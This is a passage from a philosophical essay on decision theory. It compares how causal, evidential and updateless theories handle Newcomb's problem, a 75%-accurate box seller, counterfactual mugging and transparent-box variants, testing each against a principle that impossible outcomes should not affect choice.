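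Kment accepts that the values of the acts jump when an agent becomes certain that its act is determined. In Kment's example, the agent thinks the forecast is 99% likely to be right and the opaque box 50% likely to be full. If the agent is certain that the facts beyond its influence make one act 99.99% likely but do not guarantee it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If it becomes certain that those facts determine its act, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. The values change because Kment has the agent assess each act on the assumption that the facts allow it. If the agent is certain that the facts do not determine its act, this assumption provides no evidence about the box. If it is certain that they do, assuming that the facts allow one-boxing amounts to assuming that it will one-box, which is strong evidence that the box is full. Neither CDT nor EDT has a jump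 of this kind, and anyone who shares Seidenfeld's intuition may see the jump as a reason to reject Kment's method.

The blog post *Against Newcomb* (2025) replies differently, arguing that Newcomb's problem never happens and that anyone who thinks they are facing it should reconsider. If that is right, a theory's advice about perfect predictors may have little practical importance. This reply is much less convincing against a case that requires only a moderately good predictor.

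### Losing money to a 75% predictor

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such a case. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and the buyer has no way of choosing at random that she cannot predict.

Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing $3, so buying it yields 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average. EDT therefore recommends buying neither box.

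CDT uses the probabilities the buyer assigns before taking the choice into account. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the purchase of box 1 and the purchase of box 2. Box 1 contains $3 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. The expected gain from buying that box, as CDT calculates it, is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends a purchase that loses $0.25 on average.

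The irrelevance principle does not apply here, since every outcome is possible. But if the seller were a perfect predictor, the buyer would always lose $1, and CDT's expected gain would come entirely from the impossible outcome of buying a full box. When the seller is 75% accurate, CDT assigns that outcome at least twice the probability it has given the purchase. The case thus supports a similar objection to CDT without requiring a perfect predictor or a continuity premise.

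The seller does not need to be right 75% of the time either, since any accuracy above 50% would be enough if she adjusted the prize. At 55%, for example, she could profit by offering a prize between $2 and about $2.22. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it had lost.

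They also describe a version with a guaranteed loss. The day before the sale, the seller offers to cancel it for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT expects to buy a box the next day and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the fee. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

A causal theorist might defend the purchase by appealing to Gallow's onlooker, who can see inside the boxes. The onlooker would never advise the buyer to walk away, because the seller leaves at most one box empty and so there is always at least one with $3 in it. But the buyer cannot act on this advice without picking a particular box, and whichever one it picks will probably be empty.

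Tossing a coin would help if the seller could not predict the result, since the buyer would then have at least a 50% chance of finding $3. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that standard CDT never requires an agent to randomise, and that a seller who saw the buyer toss a coin could empty both boxes.

A more promising reply is to change how the buyer handles uncertainty. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities rather than one, including a set on which box 1 is probably empty and a set on which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by the least favourable set. It would then buy neither box. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every set. A two-boxer can therefore avoid what they call "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT by giving up precise probabilities.

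## Outcomes ruled out by what the agent has learned

In the cases so far, an outcome was impossible because its act and its state could not occur together. An outcome can also become impossible because the agent learns something. A gambler who sees a coin land tails can no longer win a bet on heads, and most people would ignore the payoff for heads from then on. An agent that uses updateless reasoning may still consider that payoff, because it follows the policy that looked best before it made the observation.

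### A request for $100

The usual example comes from Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 after tails. If the coin lands tails, Omega explains all this and asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails. The agent has only just heard of the game, so it made no promise in advance, and it will never meet Omega again. Nesov also assumes that the coin is deterministic, so the agent can't pay hoping to enrich another version of itself in a parallel branch of the universe.

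A policy specifies an act for each observation the agent might make. Before the agent learns how the coin landed, the two policies have these values:

- Pay after tails: 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = $4,950
- Refuse after tails: $0

After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, whereas updateless decision theory recommends paying. One way to write the updateless calculation is to apply the evidential formula to a policy π instead of an act:

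EU(π) = Σ P(*s* | π) · *u*(π, *s*)

Here *u*(π, *s*) is the utility of following policy π in state *s*, and P is the agent's probability before the observation. The agent keeps using P after the observation, so it still weighs heads at 50% after learning that the coin landed tails.

### When does the prize become impossible?

Suppose we apply the irrelevance principle at the moment of choice. The agent knows that the coin landed tails and that it cannot change this, so the $10,000 is impossible on both the evidential and the causal readings. The size of the prize should therefore not affect its choice. If the prize were $0, the agent would have no reason to give Omega $100. By the principle, it should also refuse when the prize is $10,000.

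An updateless agent violates the principle on this reading. For a prize of *X* dollars, the policy of paying is worth 0.5*X* − 50, so the agent pays only if the prize exceeds $100. With a $50 prize, paying would lose $25 on average and the agent would refuse. Its choice therefore depends on a payoff it knows it cannot get, which is the same objection that the principle supports against CDT in Newcomb's problem. Here CDT obeys the principle, and a two-boxer could use the principle against updateless reasoning.

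Before the agent learns the result, however, the prize is still possible, so the principle permits paying but doesn't require it. EDT and updateless theories also agree then. An evidential agent that heard about the game in advance would want to commit to paying, for example by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if it later refused. The principle therefore separates EDT from updateless theories only if we specify when to judge which outcomes are impossible.

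The argument against CDT also depends on when we apply the principle. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast, a causal agent would want to commit to one-boxing, because the commitment would cause a favourable forecast. If we applied the principle only then, it would not count against CDT. Someone who wants both to take one box and to pay Omega can apply the principle after the forecast or the toss, but before the agent has observed anything. At that point, a mismatch with a perfect forecast is already impossible, but receiving the $10,000 is still possible.

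In a comment on Oesterheld's post, a LessWrong reader pointed out that what is impossible depends on what the agent knows, and suggested restricting the principle to outcomes that are impossible when the agent makes its decision. This rewording implies that the agent in Nesov's case should refuse to pay, since it first hears of the game after the toss. The implication is less clear for an agent that knew the rules beforehand and had already decided to pay, because that agent could claim it made its decision while the prize was still possible.

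### Could the agent be a simulation?

The same reader said that, very roughly, a CDT agent would behave like an evidential or updateless one if it assumed that the predictor was simulating it, because it could not tell whether it was the real agent or the simulation. The reader added that this reasoning, unlike Oesterheld's argument, also supports paying Omega.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had used this idea in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* to defend one-boxing without supposing that the future affects the past. He argued that people can base their choice on anything, such as whether the number of letters in some childhood memory is odd. A predictor that always gets the choice right must therefore be able to predict everything else about them, and Aaronson counts any such predictor as another copy of the person.

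We can test the reader's remark with arithmetic. Suppose the agent only wants the real agent to get as much money as possible, and let *r* be its probability that it is the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real agent's opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. On average, one-boxing is better by 1,000,000*r* − 1,000(1 − *r*) dollars, which is positive whenever *r* is above about 0.1%. At 50%, one-boxing is better by $499,500.

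In counterfactual mugging, Omega needs a simulation only after heads, to find out what the agent would do after tails. The simulated agent is told that the coin landed tails, so an agent that is told this can't be sure it's true. If it thinks it is 50% likely to be the simulation, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, the same as the policy was worth before the observation. With a $50 prize, paying would be worth −$25. So the causal agent makes the same choices as the updateless one, but it does not violate the irrelevance principle, because it doesn't know that the prize is impossible.

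This result depends on what the agent cares about. Aaronson told one of his readers that he was assuming the simulated person wants to maximise the real person's earnings. In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith considers a selfish agent that expects Omega to shut down the simulation as soon as it has chosen. The simulation gains nothing either way, so only the case in which the agent is real matters, and in that case CDT recommends taking both boxes. By the same reasoning, a selfish causal agent would refuse to pay Omega.

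Carlsmith also doubts that a predictor has to run a simulation that the agent might turn out to be. It might instead study the agent's genes or watch many similar people. One of Aaronson's readers joked that if his solution became famous, a predictor would only need to check whether someone knew it and accepted it. Omega's honesty causes a further difficulty in counterfactual mugging, because when the coin lands heads, Omega has to tell the simulation that it landed tails. If the agent is certain that Omega would not deceive even a simulation, it knows that the coin landed tails, and CDT again recommends refusing.

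The number of simulations also matters. Suppose Omega runs two simulations after heads and awards a prize of $80 only if both pay. An agent might assign a probability of 1/3 to being each simulation and 1/3 to being the real agent. If it expects the other simulation to pay, the causal formula values paying at (2/3) × 80 − (1/3) × 100 = $20. But before the observation, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = −$10, so an updateless agent would refuse. The reader's remark is right for a single simulation that cares about the real agent, but the possibility of being a simulation does not make CDT updateless in general.

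### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent is a harder case for the principle. The small box always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will take just the large one. The agent sees that the $1,000,000 is in the large box.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. But if the predictor is perfect, nobody can see the million and then take both boxes. An agent that is certain of this assigns zero probability to taking both once it has seen the million, so the act's value is undefined in EDT, which can evaluate only taking the large box. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) says that an important argument for CDT is that EDT can involve conditioning on the impossible.

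If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking both boxes has a small but positive probability, so EDT can evaluate the act. It values the act at $1,001,000 and recommends it, because the agent can see the money and its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. The same is true at 99.9999% accuracy. EDT's advice therefore changes as soon as the predictor is less than perfect, even though the agent sees the same boxes and money.

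An updateless agent compares policies. With a 99% predictor, and assuming that the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty, the values are:

- Take only the large box when it is full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010
- Take both boxes when the large one is full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind. It would do the same with a perfect predictor, where the policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth $1,000,000 and the policy of taking it is worth $1,000. Functional decision theory also recommends this. Its defenders point out that an evidential agent facing a fallible predictor would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the money makes it take both boxes and the predictor foresees this. They find it alarming that an agent could expect accurate information to leave it worse off.

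With a perfect predictor, the irrelevance principle also seems to favour taking only the large box. If the $1,001,000 is impossible, the agent should choose as it would if taking both boxes paid nothing. But the same reasoning favours taking only the large box even when that policy earns less. If the small box held $2,000,000 instead of $1,000, an agent that saw the million would still know that it could not take both boxes, so under the principle it should still take the million and leave the $2,000,000. An agent with a policy of taking both boxes would find the large one empty but get $2,000,000, twice as much.

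The principle goes wrong here because the agent has already seen the million. Taking both boxes then has only one possible outcome, so excluding that outcome means excluding the act. The hiker who is certain not to jump has the same problem. We can avoid it by applying the principle to policies before the agent looks in the box. A policy of taking both boxes then has a possible outcome, in which the large box is empty, and the agent can compare that outcome with getting the million.

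This solution requires the agent to have a policy for a situation it may never be in. If it would take both boxes on seeing the million, a perfect predictor will never show it the million. The agent can still have a definite response to seeing it, although some people find it meaningless to ask how an agent responds to something that never happens. For example, a thermostat's program determines what the thermostat would do at 60°C even if the room never gets that hot, and someone could find this out by reading the program. A predictor can similarly base its forecast on how the agent would respond to two full boxes.

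### Arguments over paying Omega

The main argument for letting excluded outcomes count is that agents would choose to be updateless if they could. An agent offered the chance today to become the kind that pays Omega tomorrow would expect to gain $4,950 by accepting. A theory that recommends refusing Omega therefore also recommends that its followers stop using it in such cases. This does not show that paying is rational for an agent that never made the change. Carlsmith suspects that the remaining dispute is largely verbal, since everyone agrees that it is better to be the kind of agent that pays.

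In a symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases is certain to gain $9,900, while one that refuses in both gets nothing. This makes the argument for paying stronger than in Nesov's original game, where the gain depends on luck. However, an agent can pay here without being updateless. If it expects to choose the same way whichever side comes up, paying is evidence that it will get the $10,000, which is still possible after the toss. The symmetrical version therefore gives only limited support to paying in the original.

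In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of benefit. In "all-upside" cases, updateless reasoning benefits the agent in its actual situation. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent can work out what a less powerful predictor has forecast. If the agent treats that forecast as fixed and takes both boxes, the predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. In "mixed-upside" cases such as counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and how large it seems depends entirely on the agent's earlier probabilities.

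A reader of Demski's post described the difference another way, saying that in Agent Simulates Predictor, acting differently can mean that the agent's present situation never arises, whereas an agent that refuses to pay Omega still exists and is $100 better off. By that test, transparent boxes with a perfect predictor resemble the all-upside cases, so someone could leave the $1,000 behind there and still refuse to pay Omega. Another reader rejected such a compromise, arguing that an agent that can modify itself will become fully updateless, so theories that are not fully updateless are not worth studying.

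Critics of paying Omega can appeal to Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle Carlsmith takes from the philosopher William MacAskill. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what each option would pay must choose the one that pays most. Paying Omega violates the principle, and so does leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box. Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but not decisive, partly because it so closely resembles the argument for two-boxing that appeals to an onlooker who can see inside the boxes.

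Another objection is that an updateless agent has to consider far too many possibilities. One of Nesov's readers imagined No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet one of the two and assigns probability *p* to meeting No-mega. Paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so the agent should pay only if *p* is below about 33%. Meeting Omega would normally reduce *p* to zero, but an updateless agent must keep using its earlier estimate. Defenders reply that nobody has more reason to expect No-mega than Omega. Even so, the right policy depends on the probability the agent once gave to meeting beings it now knows it has not met.

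Carlsmith's main worry is that it is unclear which earlier beliefs the agent should use. He replaces the coin with a digit of pi that Omega has not yet looked up. There may never have been a time when the agent knew Omega's rules but not the digit, so the agent may have to reason from a state of knowledge that nobody has ever been in. Going back further doesn't help, because few people would want to be bound by what they believed as children.

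Demski thinks the difficulty is worse when the question is mathematical. If Omega's prize depended on whether some large number was prime, the agent would have to ignore enough mathematics to leave the answer open but remember enough to understand the game. He sees no clear line between what to ignore and what to remember. In the discussion of his post, a reader imagines Omega asking for $1 because it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4. The second prime is 3, and an agent ignorant enough to find this offer attractive would be easy to exploit.

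Refusing to learn can also hurt agents when they bargain. In the game of Chicken, each player does best by being aggressive while the other gives way, but both do very badly if neither gives way. A player who waits to see what the other will do can be bullied, so each has a reason to commit to aggression before finding out anything. If both are updateless and each expects the other to give way, they may both commit and get the worst result. A player who learned about the other first would have avoided this, but would also have lost the advantage of committing first.
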